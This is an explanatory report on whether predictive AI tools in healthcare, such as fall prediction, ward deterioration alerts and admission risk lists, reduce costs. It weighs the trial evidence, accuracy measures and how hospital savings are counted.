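# Does predictive AI that prevents health emergencies lower healthcare costs? The evidence and the measurement problems

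## The claim and the steps from a warning to a saving

Predictive AI is software that uses patient data to estimate how likely a person is to have a given health event within a set time. The event may be a fall, a sudden deterioration on a hospital ward, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or an emergency admission. Health services and insurers use it so that staff can act before the event happens. Many also expect it to save money, because emergency care is expensive.

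NHS England's March 2025 announcement, *Nationwide roll out of artificial intelligence tool that predicts falls and viruses*, contains one of the largest claims of this kind. The tool comes from Cera, a home-care company. Carers, relatives and health staff enter updates in an app, which tracks signs such as blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. According to NHS England, the tool predicts the risk of a fall with 97% accuracy and raises up to 5,000 high-risk alerts a day. NHS England also says the tool prevents up to 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day and saves England's public health service over £1 million a day.

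If 5,000 alerts lead to 2,000 prevented events, then for two in every five alerts, the person would otherwise have fallen or gone into hospital, and the staff's response prevented it. That would be a remarkable rate for any preventive service. A saving of £1 million over 2,000 events is £500 each. The same announcement puts falls and fractures among older people at over 4 million bed days and about £2 billion a year, which is also roughly £500 per bed day. The average prevented event would therefore save about as much as one day in a hospital bed, which is consistent with a count made up largely of falls that would not have led to a hospital stay. These calculations are rough because some of the figures are maximums and others are minimums. The Independent reported a larger total, more than £1 billion since 2023, from an analysis by Faculty AI, a data-science company with NHS contracts.

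Cigna Healthcare (2026), the health-benefits division of an American insurer, announced in July that predictive models would help its clinicians reach 20% more customers with complex or chronic conditions. It expects medical costs to fall by $2,000 a year for each customer who engages, and by $200 million in total over three years. Those figures imply 100,000 customer-years of support, or an average of about 33,000 people engaged at any time. Fortune (2026) reported the $200 million as a projection. That figure is a reduction in medical costs and may not subtract what Cigna pays its nurses to make the calls.

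In England, NHS North East London, which plans and funds care for over two million residents, expects its own programme to support more than 9,000 patients by March 2027. It estimates that hospitals would need 200 to 300 fewer bed days if the results so far hold up. The claim does not say over what period, so the size of the saving is unclear. If 300 bed days is the total, the programme would save one day for every 30 people supported, which could hardly pay for the support. If it is a monthly figure, the programme would save one day a year for every two or three people.

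### Two uses of a prediction

In hospitals, the software works as an early-warning system. It recalculates each patient's risk score from data already in the electronic record, typically pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, laboratory results and nurses' observations. When the score crosses a threshold, the software alerts a nurse, a doctor or a rapid response team, a group with critical-care skills that comes to the bedside on ordinary wards. Whoever responds can examine the patient, start oxygen, fluids or antibiotics, or arrange a move to intensive care. They usually have to act within hours.

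Staff often have to decide whether an alert deserves a response. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that removed this decision by calling the rapid response team automatically. Fewer inpatients died with the system in use, and the team went out more often. The result is an association, not a finding from a randomised trial. More call-outs also take more staff time, so even if the system did reduce deaths, its effect on cost would still be unknown.

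Outside hospitals, the main use is risk stratification, ranking people by their predicted risk of an emergency so that care can go to those near the top. These predictions look further ahead than those made in hospitals, often months, and draw on broader data. West Yorkshire Health and Care Partnership (2025) described how analysts in Wakefield link NHS records with data from social care, housing and other services. Their tool sorts people into high, medium or low risk of admission, and neighbourhood health teams receive the lists. The aim was to find a group of 3 to 4% of the population that accounts for a high share of emergency admissions.

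The help a team can then offer varies widely. NHS England's *Artificial intelligence to help boost NHS winter response and prevent avoidable admissions* (2023) described four general practices in Somerset where health coaches, nurses or GPs contact the people most at risk and may refer them to a specialist or arrange a food parcel. In north east London, the offer is clinical coaching by telephone. According to *AI for Urgent and Emergency Care in North East London* (Hunt, Lloyd-Jukes, Gilluley and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on local health records identifies people whose risk of an unplanned admission is rising, clinicians screen them for eligibility, and those who pass can choose to enrol. Cera's tool falls between the hospital and community uses because it closely tracks the vital signs of people at home. An alert may lead to a GP consultation, a district nurse's visit or a pharmacist's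 review of their medicines.

### The argument as premises

For a prediction to lower costs in any of these settings, six things have to be true:

1. The model finds people who will have an incident if nothing changes.
2. Staff act on the warning.
3. The action prevents some of the incidents.
4. Each prevented incident avoids spending.
5. The avoided spending exceeds the cost of the tool and of the extra care.
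6. The algorithm made the difference, and not some other change in care or in the patients.

Most publicity for predictive AI supports the first premise with an accuracy figure and then goes straight to the fifth. People drop out at the steps in between. Clinicians rule out some of the people on a list, and others don't answer the phone. In north east London, unanswered calls fell from 28% to 14% after the programme began calling from an NHS-branded number. Some of those who answer decline. UCLPartners' *Adopting innovations and scaling them fast*, an account by one of the programme's partners, reports that more than half of the patients contacted accepted, while NHS North East London reports that almost three quarters of those invited did. Even on the higher figure, about a quarter of the people invited receive no coaching, so identifying them accurately produces no saving.

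Not all of a hospital's costs fall when one patient stays away, so the fourth premise, which looks like the safest, is hard to apply in practice. Whether spending counts as avoided also depends on whose budget is being measured.

The UK government's *Impact statement* (2026) on its ten-year health plan finds a "strong logic case" that more support and monitoring in the community will reduce hospital attendances and admissions, but its review of the evidence on moving services out of hospital reports "mixed impacts on health service costs". In Mid-Nottinghamshire, where health and social care services joined up, reductions in hospital use took two to six years to appear. In the Vanguards, a national integration programme, early reductions in emergency admissions from care homes shrank quickly once the funding stopped. Elsewhere, a growing volume of community services cancelled out the savings.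 None of this evidence is specific to AI, but it concerns the kind of care that follows when a risk list identifies a patient, and better software for producing the list does not make that care cheaper.

### Why prevention often costs more than it saves

Economists had reasons to doubt this argument well before it was applied to AI. *Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein, 2008) drew on hundreds of earlier studies and found that slightly fewer than 20% of preventive services save money, while the rest add to costs. The Congressional Budget Office (2009), which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, relied on that finding when it replied to a congressman that more prevention would generally not lower federal spending.

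The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that doctors cannot tell in advance who will become seriously ill, so for each case they avert, they treat many people who would have stayed well. An early test or a cheap drug may well save money on a patient who would have fallen ill, but the small costs of treating everyone else add up. Its letter cites a study of widely recommended measures against heart disease and stroke, such as controlling blood pressure and cholesterol in people at risk. Over 30 years, the measures would prevent many heart attacks and strokes, but the savings would cover only about a tenth of the cost.

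A measure that adds to spending may still be worth having. A cost-saving measure lowers total cost, while a cost-effective one improves health enough to justify its extra cost. Health economists usually measure the improvement in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. According to *An Ounce of Prevention* (Newhouse, 2020), about 20% of preventive measures save money and about another 60% improve health for less than $100,000 per QALY. Newhouse considers it misguided to ask how much money prevention saves, and prefers to think of prevention as insurance against a harm that may never come. That is a sensible way to decide what to buy, but it is less useful to a hospital whose supplier has promised that the tool will pay for itself.

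These findings may carry over only partly to predictive AI, because they come largely from vaccines, screening and long-term drug treatment, where years can pass between the cost and the benefit. An alert about a patient who may collapse tonight is closer to treatment than to screening, so the 20% figure doesn't give the odds that such an alert saves money. But in the same review, the share of treatments for existing conditions that save money was also only about 20%.

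Predictive AI could address the weakness the economists identified. Doctors do not know who will fall ill, so a tool that predicts this should reduce the number of people treated for each event avoided. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that preventive care can bring the largest benefits relative to its costs when it goes to the people most likely to suffer the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Prevention Save Health-Care Dollars?* reported that Cohen and colleagues had made a similar point, namely that screening and counselling do better in high-risk groups.

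The reply can be put as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person would have an emergency admission without help, *r* the share of those admissions that the help prevents, *S* the spending that each prevented admission avoids, *c* the cost of helping one person, and *t* the cost of the software per person flagged. Then the programme saves money only if

*p* × *r* × *S* > *c* + *t*

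and the number of people helped for each admission avoided is 1 / (*p* × *r*).

Whether prevention saves money can depend on the risk of the people who receive it. Suppose, using invented figures, that coaching costs £200 a person, prevents one in five of the admissions that would otherwise have happened, and saves £3,000 for each admission avoided. If 1,000 people with a 5% risk of admission are coached, admissions fall from 50 to 40. The service coaches 100 people for each admission avoided and spends £200,000 to save £30,000. If the 1,000 people instead have a 40% risk, admissions fall from 400 to 320. The service then coaches 12.5 people for each admission avoided, and the same £200,000 saves £240,000, which leaves £40,000 towards the software. Before any charge for the software, coaching breaks even at a risk of one in three.

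So the reply is right about *p*, but it assumes *r* stays the same. If coaching prevents only one admission in ten among the sickest people, the second programme avoids £120,000 in admission costs and loses money again. A model's accuracy has no bearing on whether help works as well for people at the top of the list as for those lower down, which is a medical question.

Better prediction also still leaves false alarms, especially when the event is rare. Newhouse cites a large study of mammography in which the test detected about 87% of the cancers present. For every 1,000 women screened, it flagged 116, of whom 111 did not have breast cancer but still needed further investigation. A false fall alert similarly adds costs by sending a nurse to a patient who would not have fallen.

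### What would have happened otherwise

An avoided admission is a hospital stay that would have happened without the intervention but did not, so nobody can observe one. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, and 300 of them enter hospital as emergencies in the year after coaching begins. Whether the coaching worked depends on how many would have gone in without it, which might be 400, 300 or 250.

The obvious ways to estimate how many admissions would have happened without the programme are all poor. The model's forecast may be too high, and it is based on past patients, who received the care available then. Participants' admissions in the previous year are misleading because programmes tend to enrol people at their worst, when many would have improved anyway. People who decline the programme differ from those who accept it. Cigna Healthcare cites a 42% reduction in avoidable inpatient stays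 among customers who engage early with its support, but gives no comparison group. Customers who answer a nurse's call promptly may well be more likely to take their tablets and keep their appointments.

A randomised trial randomly assigns each flagged person who agrees to take part to either coaching or usual care. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, illness, motivation and things that nobody recorded. Other changes during the year, such as a mild winter or a new clinic, reach both groups. The usual-care group therefore provides an estimate of how many coached people would have entered hospital without coaching. If 300 of 1,000 coached people enter hospital and 360 of 1,000 others do, the best estimate is that coaching avoided 60 admissions. Chance alone still leaves a range of roughly 20 to 100, and smaller trials leave more uncertainty. Costs vary more than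 admissions do, because a few very long stays can make up much of the bill, so a trial large enough to detect fewer admissions may be too small to detect a saving.

Where researchers have not randomised, they can try to build a similar comparison group afterwards. The interim results from north east London rest on propensity score matching, in which analysts compare each participant with people whose recorded characteristics gave them a similar chance of taking part. Hunt and colleagues report a statistically significant reduction in bed days, larger than the one in the programme's earlier evidence. NHS North East London's *The AI for Urgent and Emergency Care Prevention Programme* gives that earlier reduction as 25%, based on a decade of evidence that included a randomised trial. The independent evaluation now under way will also use matching, with four comparison patients for each person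 coached. Matching is much better than counting admissions before and after, but analysts can match only on what the records contain, and medical records rarely show whether a patient would be willing to accept coaching.

Researchers testing alerts in hospitals usually have to randomise whole wards or hospitals instead of individual patients, a design called a cluster trial, because a nurse who has learned from a month of alerts cannot care for the next patient as if the alerts had never existed.

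What researchers randomise also determines which premise they test. A trial that randomly gives coaching to half of the people the model flags measures what coaching does for those people. It doesn't show whether a GP's own list, or a simple rule such as two emergency admissions in the past year, would have picked people just as well. To measure what the algorithm adds, researchers would have to randomise the selection method and offer the same coaching to both groups.

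## Why predicting an incident does not mean preventing it

Trials like those just described test whether care changed what happened to patients. The accuracy figures that suppliers publish measure only how closely the software's scores matched what happened afterwards. A hypothetical hospital treats 10,000 patients on its wards in a year, and 300 of them deteriorate. Its early-warning system raises alerts about 1,200 patients, including 180 of the 300 who deteriorate.

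### What accuracy figures measure

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 180 of 1,200, or 15%. A hospital can usually raise one only by lowering the other. Lowering the score that triggers an alert catches more of the 300 but also flags more patients who would not have deteriorated. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If only 150 of the 10,000 patients deteriorated, and the model had the same sensitivity and wrongly flagged the same share of the other patients, only 8% of its alerts would be correct.

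Accuracy, the share of all patients a model classifies correctly, can mislead badly when events are rare. The invented model is right for 89% of patients. A system that never raised an alert would be right for 97%, because 9,700 of the 10,000 patients do not deteriorate. NHS England quotes the same figure, 97%, for Cera's fall predictions. Cera's model may be very good, but the percentage means little unless we know what share of its clients fall and what counts as a correct prediction.

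Researchers more often report the area under the curve (AUC or AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is the share of patients who do not deteriorate but are flagged anyway, at every possible alert threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds and does not depend on how common the event is, a model with an AUC of 0.9 can still produce mostly false alarms on a ward.

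Researchers can calculate all of these figures from old records, even if no one saw an alert, so none of them measures prevention. Prevention also makes them worse. If staff respond to a correct alert and the patient stays well, the record shows an alert with no deterioration, which counts as a false alarm.

### From an alert to an avoided event

Suppose that staff at the invented hospital act on 70% of the 180 true alerts, which makes 126 patients, and that acting prevents one deterioration in five. Then

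events avoided = 300 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 25

The hospital avoids about 8% of its deteriorations and raises about 48 alerts for each one avoided. The model's measured positive predictive value also falls from 15% to 13%, although the software has not changed.

| Change to the invented hospital | Events avoided |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| The model flags all 300 deteriorating patients | 42 |
| Staff act on every true alert | 36 |
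| The model flags all 300 and staff act every time | 60 |
| Action prevents two in five | 50 |
| Action prevents one in ten | 13 |
| Only 150 patients deteriorate | 13 |
| The model raises 600 alerts, still including the 180 true ones | 25 |

Because the formula is a product, a 10% improvement in any term avoids 10% more events, but some terms have more room to improve than others. Sensitivity can rise by at most two-thirds and the response rate by less than half. Even with a perfect model and a perfect response, 240 of the 300 patients would deteriorate, because the available treatment prevents only one event in five. Treatment effectiveness has the most room to improve, and it depends more on medicine and staffing than on software.

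Halving the false alarms saves work but doesn't prevent any events by itself, though staff who see fewer false alarms may respond to more of the true ones. Staff may respond to a smaller share of true alarms when a hospital lowers the alert threshold to catch more patients. Suppose the model then flags 240 of the 300 but produces 2,400 alerts, and tired staff act on only half of the true ones. The hospital avoids 24 events, one fewer than before.

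The one-in-five figure must count only incidents that staff would not have prevented without the software. Nurses and doctors already spot many deteriorating patients themselves, and an alert about someone they are already treating adds nothing. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in an emergency department. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60% without it. The alert therefore led to about eight more patients in every hundred being treated within the hour, while 60 would have been treated in that time anyway. Across the 11 studies in the review, AUCs often exceeded 0.80, but the evidence that patients did better was inconsistent.

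A benefit this small is also hard to detect. A trial would need about 70,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 300 to 275 deteriorations per 10,000 patients, and more if it randomised whole wards.

### Where a more complex model adds something

If the treatment stays the same, a better model can help only by finding patients whom the existing method misses. The Danish study *Complex models, marginal benefits* estimated how many that would be, using records of 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. It compared how well two methods predicted death within 24 hours. One was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history. Because treatment can make a correct warning look wrong, the researchers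 reweighted the data to reduce that distortion.

The machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.902 for NEWS. To measure the practical value of that difference, the researchers calculated net benefit, which is the number of correct identifications minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on how many patients clinicians are willing to check to find one real case. If clinicians at the invented hospital would check ten patients to find one, they accept nine false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm subtracts a ninth of a correct identification. The 180 true alerts and 1,020 false ones then have a net benefit of about 67 correct identifications.

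On this measure, the machine-learning model made at most 1.8 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients than NEWS. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* with slightly different numbers, which *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) breaks down by risk. The gain over NEWS was 0.9 identifications per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a score of 7 or more. Few patients score that high, so the gain across all patients was only 1.9 per 10,000.

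Yesil's title goes further than the data, because the study measured how well patients were identified, not whether they were helped. According to the preprint, only some correct identifications lead to a life saved. If staff acted on 70% of the extra identifications and saved one in five of those patients, as at the invented hospital, the gain of 1.9 identifications per 10,000 admissions would mean one death avoided for every 38,000 admissions. In the high-risk group, it would be one for about every 900. A hospital could therefore sensibly use the complex model only for patients whose simple score is already high.

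The Danish researchers also tested a shorter NEWS that left out blood pressure and temperature. They estimated that it would save about three minutes per patient encounter, equivalent to 98 full-time posts a year. It performed almost as well as the full score for low-risk patients, but Yesil reports 60.2 fewer identifications per 10,000 in the high-risk group. The possible time saving came from taking fewer measurements in patients who were probably safe, which requires no complex model.

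### Risk and impactibility

The patients whose outcomes a complex model predicts best may not be the ones care can help most. Impactibility is how much the available intervention can lower a person's risk, and it can be low even when the risk is high. Someone with several failing organs may be almost certain to deteriorate whatever the staff do. A patient with an early infection has a lower risk, but antibiotics may remove much of it.

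Suppose, again with invented figures, that a response team can visit 1,000 patients and must choose between two groups of that size. In the first group, 60% will deteriorate without a visit and 58% with one. In the second, 20% will deteriorate without a visit and 12% with one. Visiting the first group therefore prevents 20 events, and visiting the second prevents 80. A perfectly accurate risk model would rank the first group higher, so a team that followed the ranking would prevent a quarter as many events as it could have.

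*Integrating care for high-risk patients in England using the virtual ward model* applies the same reasoning to people living at home. A programme to avoid hospital admissions has to find those who are both at high risk and likely to respond to it.

Choosing patients by how much an intervention is likely to help them requires a different kind of model. A risk model estimates each person's chance of the event under the care that patients in the training data received. A benefit model estimates that chance with and without the intervention, and ranks people by the difference. Estimating the difference, like counting avoided admissions, requires a comparison group. Ordinary records provide a poor one because staff give more help to sicker patients, which can make useful help look harmful. Randomised trials provide a better one, but few hospitals have enough trial data.

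*Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* applied this approach to patients of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. The aim was to match high-need, high-cost patients with the case-management programmes that might benefit them. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that each model must be tailored to one programme and one population. If a health service replaces telephone coaching with home visits, patients' risk of admission without help stays the same, but the old estimates of who benefits may no longer hold.

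Such a model still has to account for risk, because treatment can't prevent an event that was never going to happen. The best candidates are often people with a substantial risk that treatment can reduce, and they may rank some way below the people at highest risk.

### Trials of hospital alerts

Some warnings do save lives. The best evidence comes from a cluster trial of a system called CONCERN. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) first reported the trial as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the paper the following April.

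CONCERN estimates a patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24 hours from signs that a nurse is worried. Nurses who notice a small change, such as paler skin or slight confusion, tend to check the patient more often and write more notes than hospital policy requires, and the model detects these patterns. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

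The researchers randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, half to display the icon and half to continue without it. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The analysis excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. Many of these patients' deaths could not or should not have been prevented by an alert.

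On the units with the icon, 181 patients died in 33,024 stays, compared with 265 in 27,869 on the other units. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and time in intensive care, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (confidence interval 22% to 47%), and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, which is consistent with staff acting sooner. Rossetti and colleagues found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days.

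The count of deaths includes only patients for whom death was the first of the events that the researchers tracked. It leaves out anyone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there later, so a system that sends more people to intensive care could appear to prevent more deaths than it does. The extra transfers are probably too few to explain the whole result, because the units with the icon had about 60 more transfers and about 130 fewer deaths than expected, after adjusting for the different sizes of the two groups. Still, the trial's figure does not measure the effect on all deaths in hospital.

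Alerts also helped in a second randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Software analysed recordings of the heart's electrical activity and warned physicians about patients with a high predicted risk of death. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and the alerts reduced deaths from any cause, its primary outcome.

The case is weaker for sepsis alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined 36 studies. In the 30 non-randomised studies, patients whose care included alerts had a 31% lower risk of death. In the six randomised trials, the reduction was 15%, with a confidence interval from a 39% reduction to a 17% increase. Alerts based on machine learning seemed to work best, with a 44% reduction, but that estimate comes from four studies, only one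 of which was randomised, and it had 142 patients.

The 2026 study of automatic calls to the rapid response team, by Nahass and colleagues, was also not randomised. It compared patients before and after 11 hospitals in New Jersey's RWJBarnabas Health system adopted the calls. The Epic Deterioration Index, software that comes with a widely used electronic record, recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and notified the team directly when a patient reached the highest-risk category. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of stays in which the team responded rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

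Those raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of dying. After adjustment for patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from a change in the patients. The adjusted figure still implies one death avoided for fewer than four extra call-outs. That would be an extraordinary success rate for a team visit, so other parts of the programme probably contributed. The hospitals had also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record, and the researchers credit the combination rather than the algorithm alone. The index is not an especially accurate predictor. When Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores, it ranked patients less well than NEWS, a simple score.

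### Why fewer deaths need not lower costs

Saving a patient's life can increase hospital spending, because the patient may then need a week in intensive care, two more on a ward, and rehabilitation. At the raw rates from the RWJBarnabas hospitals, 45 more of every 1,000 high-risk patients survive after the change, and the rapid response team attends 122 more stays. If each extra survivor stays ten days longer than if they had died (an invented figure), the hospital provides 450 additional bed days. Early treatment might offset some of these by sparing other patients a long illness. Saving 45 lives may be well worth the extra bed days, but it does not reduce spending.

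Of the CONCERN results, length of stay matters most for cost. The average stay was 157.9 hours on units with the icon and 172.7 hours on the others. Rossetti and colleagues describe this as an 11.2% reduction, but the two averages and their adjusted ratio of 0.914 both give about 8.6%. Over 10,000 patients, the difference of about 15 hours each comes to roughly 6,200 bed days, far more than the extra survivors would use.

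It is hard to see how the alerts could have saved 6,200 bed days per 10,000 patients. On the trial's raw figures, 10,000 patients with the icon would have about 40 fewer deaths and 124 fewer cases of sepsis than 10,000 without it. If preventing those events explained the whole difference, each would have to save 38 bed days, yet preventing a death usually lengthens a stay. Most of the difference must therefore come from patients who had neither event. Perhaps a green icon reassured doctors that a patient could go home. Also, 12 of the 37 units without the icon were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 with it. The analysis of deaths accounted for time in intensive care, but the ratio for length of stay did not. The 15-hour reduction in length of stay is therefore much weaker evidence than the fall in deaths.

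Intensive care is among the most expensive care a hospital provides, and studies differ on whether alerts increase its use. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose in the CONCERN trial and did not change significantly at RWJBarnabas. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a Stanford study of the same Epic index, linked it to fewer escalations in care. More transfers do not necessarily mean more spending, because a patient who arrives early may need two days in intensive care instead of ten. To measure the effect on spending, researchers would have to add up the days and treatments used with and without alerts, including those of patients who survived because of the alert.

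## What counts as a saving, and for whom

To calculate savings, researchers have to put a price on the days and treatments that alerts avoid, and one hospital stay can have four different prices. The charge is what the hospital bills. The tariff is the fixed price that a payer, such as an insurer or a national health service, sets for a type of stay. The average cost is the hospital's total cost divided by its number of cases. The marginal cost is the change in spending when the hospital treats one more or one fewer case.

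When a hospital avoids a stay, its spending falls only by the marginal cost, which is usually well below the average cost and much harder to estimate. Analysts therefore tend to use one of the other prices. Kroon, Stadhouders and colleagues (2023), in *Why Reducing Low-Value Care Fails to Bend the Cost Curve*, report that researchers estimating the savings from dropping tests and operations of little benefit likewise often use list prices or average costs and present the result as money saved.

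The average cost of a bed day can be much higher than what a hospital saves by avoiding one. An Australian evaluation, *Cost effectiveness of antimicrobial catheters in the intensive care unit*, put the average cost of a day at AU$3,021 in intensive care and AU$843 on a general ward. If the day is not needed, a hospital manager can recover only the cost of the fluids, dressings, drugs and similar items that the patient would have used. The last days of a stay also cost less than the first, because patients need the most care at the start. For this reason Monitor, then the regulator of English health services, warned in *Moving healthcare closer to home* (2015) against valuing shorter stays at the average cost of a bed day.

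### How much of a hospital's cost is fixed

Kroon and colleagues divide hospital costs into three types. Variable costs, such as drugs and disposable equipment, fall as soon as the hospital treats fewer patients. Semi-variable costs, such as the pay of hourly staff, fall only when patient numbers have dropped far enough for managers to cut a shift. Fixed costs, such as buildings and administration, do not depend on the number of patients.

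Estimates of the share of hospital costs that is fixed vary widely. *Distribution of variable vs fixed costs of hospital care* (1999) classified every item in the 1993 budget of a large public teaching hospital in Chicago as fixed or variable. Of the $429 million total, 84% was fixed and 16% variable. On that estimate, avoiding a stay with an average cost of $10,000 would save $1,600.

MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2015) disputes that figure. MedPAC, which advises the US Congress on Medicare, criticised the Chicago study for assuming that all labour costs were fixed. It compared 137 hospitals that lost more than a tenth of their inpatients between 2011 and 2012 (16% on average) with 111 that gained more than a tenth (20% on average). If all costs had been fixed, the cost per patient would have grown about 36 percentage points faster in the shrinking hospitals. It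 grew 3.6 points faster, which implies that only about 10% of costs were fixed over the year. A second calculation, using total revenue, put the fixed share at 30%. The share was about half in small hospitals, partly because a hospital with one nurse on the night shift still needs that nurse when it has fewer patients.

A more recent estimate falls in between. According to *Marketshift Industry Concerns & Analysis* (2025), from Maryland's hospital regulator, the Health Services Cost Review Commission (HSCRC), about 57% of hospital operating costs in the state vary with the number of patients, ranging from 39% for operating rooms to 79% for drugs and supplies. HSCRC needs the estimate to decide how much money should follow a patient who moves from one hospital to another. Its staff noted that the data may make costs look more fixed than they need to be, because Maryland hospitals that lose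 patients to a competitor keep half of the revenue and so have less reason to cut their costs.

Most of the disagreement is about whether to count salaries as fixed or variable costs. At the Chicago hospital, pay for staff who served individual patients made up 52% of total costs. Counting it as variable would raise the variable share from 16% to about 68%, close to the lower of MedPAC's two estimates. So the saving from an avoided stay depends mainly on whether the hospital then employs fewer people.

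A few avoided events rarely have that effect. The invented hospital in the previous section avoids 25 deteriorations a year. If each would have added six days to a stay, the hospital frees 150 bed days, or 0.4 of a bed for a year. *What is a hospital bed day worth?* (Page, Barnett and Graves, 2017) reports that Australian hospital chief executives said they close beds in blocks of four, because only then can they move staff. Freeing four beds for a year would take about 240 avoided events, all on the same ward. Emergency care makes closing beds even harder, because a hospital needs enough staff for its busiest nights.

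MedPAC's low estimates of fixed costs come from hospitals that lost about one patient in six and 8% of their revenue, so their managers had a reason and an opportunity to cut staff. Having 25 fewer deteriorations among 10,000 patients gives managers neither, so the Chicago figure is probably more accurate for most alert systems in the first year or two. A much larger effect could make staff cuts possible. If the icon in the CONCERN trial really caused the shorter stays there, it would free about 17 beds for every 10,000 patients a year, enough to close more than half of a 28-bed ward.

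### The invented hospital's accounts

The money side of an early-warning system comes down to one line:

net saving = events avoided × cost avoided per event − alert handling − licence and upkeep − extra tests and treatment

Suppose that a deterioration at the invented hospital has an average cost of €10,000 and a marginal cost of €3,000. Staff time costs €50 per alert, or €60,000 for all 1,200 alerts. The tool costs €100,000 a year, including upkeep. We assume for now that the alerts lead to no extra tests or treatment.

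At average cost, the 25 avoided events are worth €250,000, and the hospital appears to save €90,000. At marginal cost, they are worth €75,000, and it loses €85,000. Only the value assigned to each avoided event differs between the two calculations. Published estimates of the variable share differ enough to produce either a net saving or a net loss.

| Share of the €10,000 that the hospital stops spending | Net saving |
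|---|---|
| 100% (average cost) | €90,000 |
| 80% (the share MedPAC considers reasonable) | €40,000 |
| 57% (HSCRC) | −€17,500 |
| 30% (the marginal cost assumed here) | −€85,000 |
| 16% (*Distribution of variable vs fixed costs of hospital care*) | −€120,000 |

The hospital breaks even at 64%. A supplier that values avoided events at average cost can therefore report a saving that does not appear in the hospital's accounts.

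At marginal cost, the hospital would need to avoid 54 events a year to break even. Halving the number of alerts to 600 would still leave a loss of €55,000. Doubling the effect of treatment, so that staff prevent two deteriorations in five, would avoid 50 events but still leave a loss of €10,000. If the number of alerts stayed at 1,200 but they covered all 300 deteriorating patients and staff acted every time, the hospital would avoid 60 events and gain €20,000. The cost of extra tests could easily exceed that gain, since a €100 blood test after every alert would add €120,000 a year.

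If nurses' salaries count as fixed when an avoided event saves their time, they should also count as fixed when an alert takes up their time. If nurses already on the ward handle the alerts without extra pay, the €60,000 for their time is not a cash expense either. On a cash basis, the hospital then saves €75,000 and pays €100,000 for the tool, so it loses €25,000. The nurses' time still has value, because they would have spent it on other patients.

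### What happens to a freed bed

Public-sector accountants have terms for this difference. NHS Wales' *Comprehensive Investment Appraisal (CIA) Model* (2019), a guide to making the case for health service investments, calls a benefit cash-releasing if budgets fall by its value. Staff time that a project frees in small amounts is non-cash-releasing, and a project cannot count on it for funding. In the guide's example of turning the second kind into the first, a change saves five full-time employees a fifth of their time each, and managers could then reorganise the work so that four people do it. The wage bill stays the same until they do.

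Hospitals rarely leave a freed bed empty. Kroon and colleagues cite Roemer's law, an old rule of health economics that a bed built is a bed filled. When there is a waiting list, staff and patients have good reason to resist closing beds, so another patient takes the freed bed. Spending may then rise, because the cheap last days of one stay are replaced by the expensive first days of another. This is why Rauh, Wadsworth and Weeks, in *The fixed-cost dilemma*, treat shorter stays and fewer readmissions as measures of added capacity, not money saved.

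Cera's fall-prediction tool is claimed to prevent 2,000 events a day and save the NHS £1 million a day. At about one bed day each, those events would fill about 2,000 beds, or some 70 wards. NHS spending would fall by close to £1 million a day only if hospitals closed that many beds or avoided opening them.

A refilled bed can still be a very good result, because the person who gets it may have been waiting in pain for a new hip or lying on a trolley in the emergency department. *Economics and Preventing Hospital-acquired Infection* therefore values the bed days freed by prevention according to the new admissions they make possible. The estimated value of those admissions depends on the method used. Sandmann, Robotham and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed-days*, reviewed the methods and applied them to an imaginary patient who occupies a bed for ten days, long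 enough to treat two other patients.

| What the ten bed days represent | Value |
|---|---|
| Income from the two other patients, minus the cost of treating them | £2,000 |
| Variable cost of the first patient | £3,500 |
| Full cost of the first patient | £7,000 |
| Health the two others would gain, minus the cost of treating them | £14,000 |
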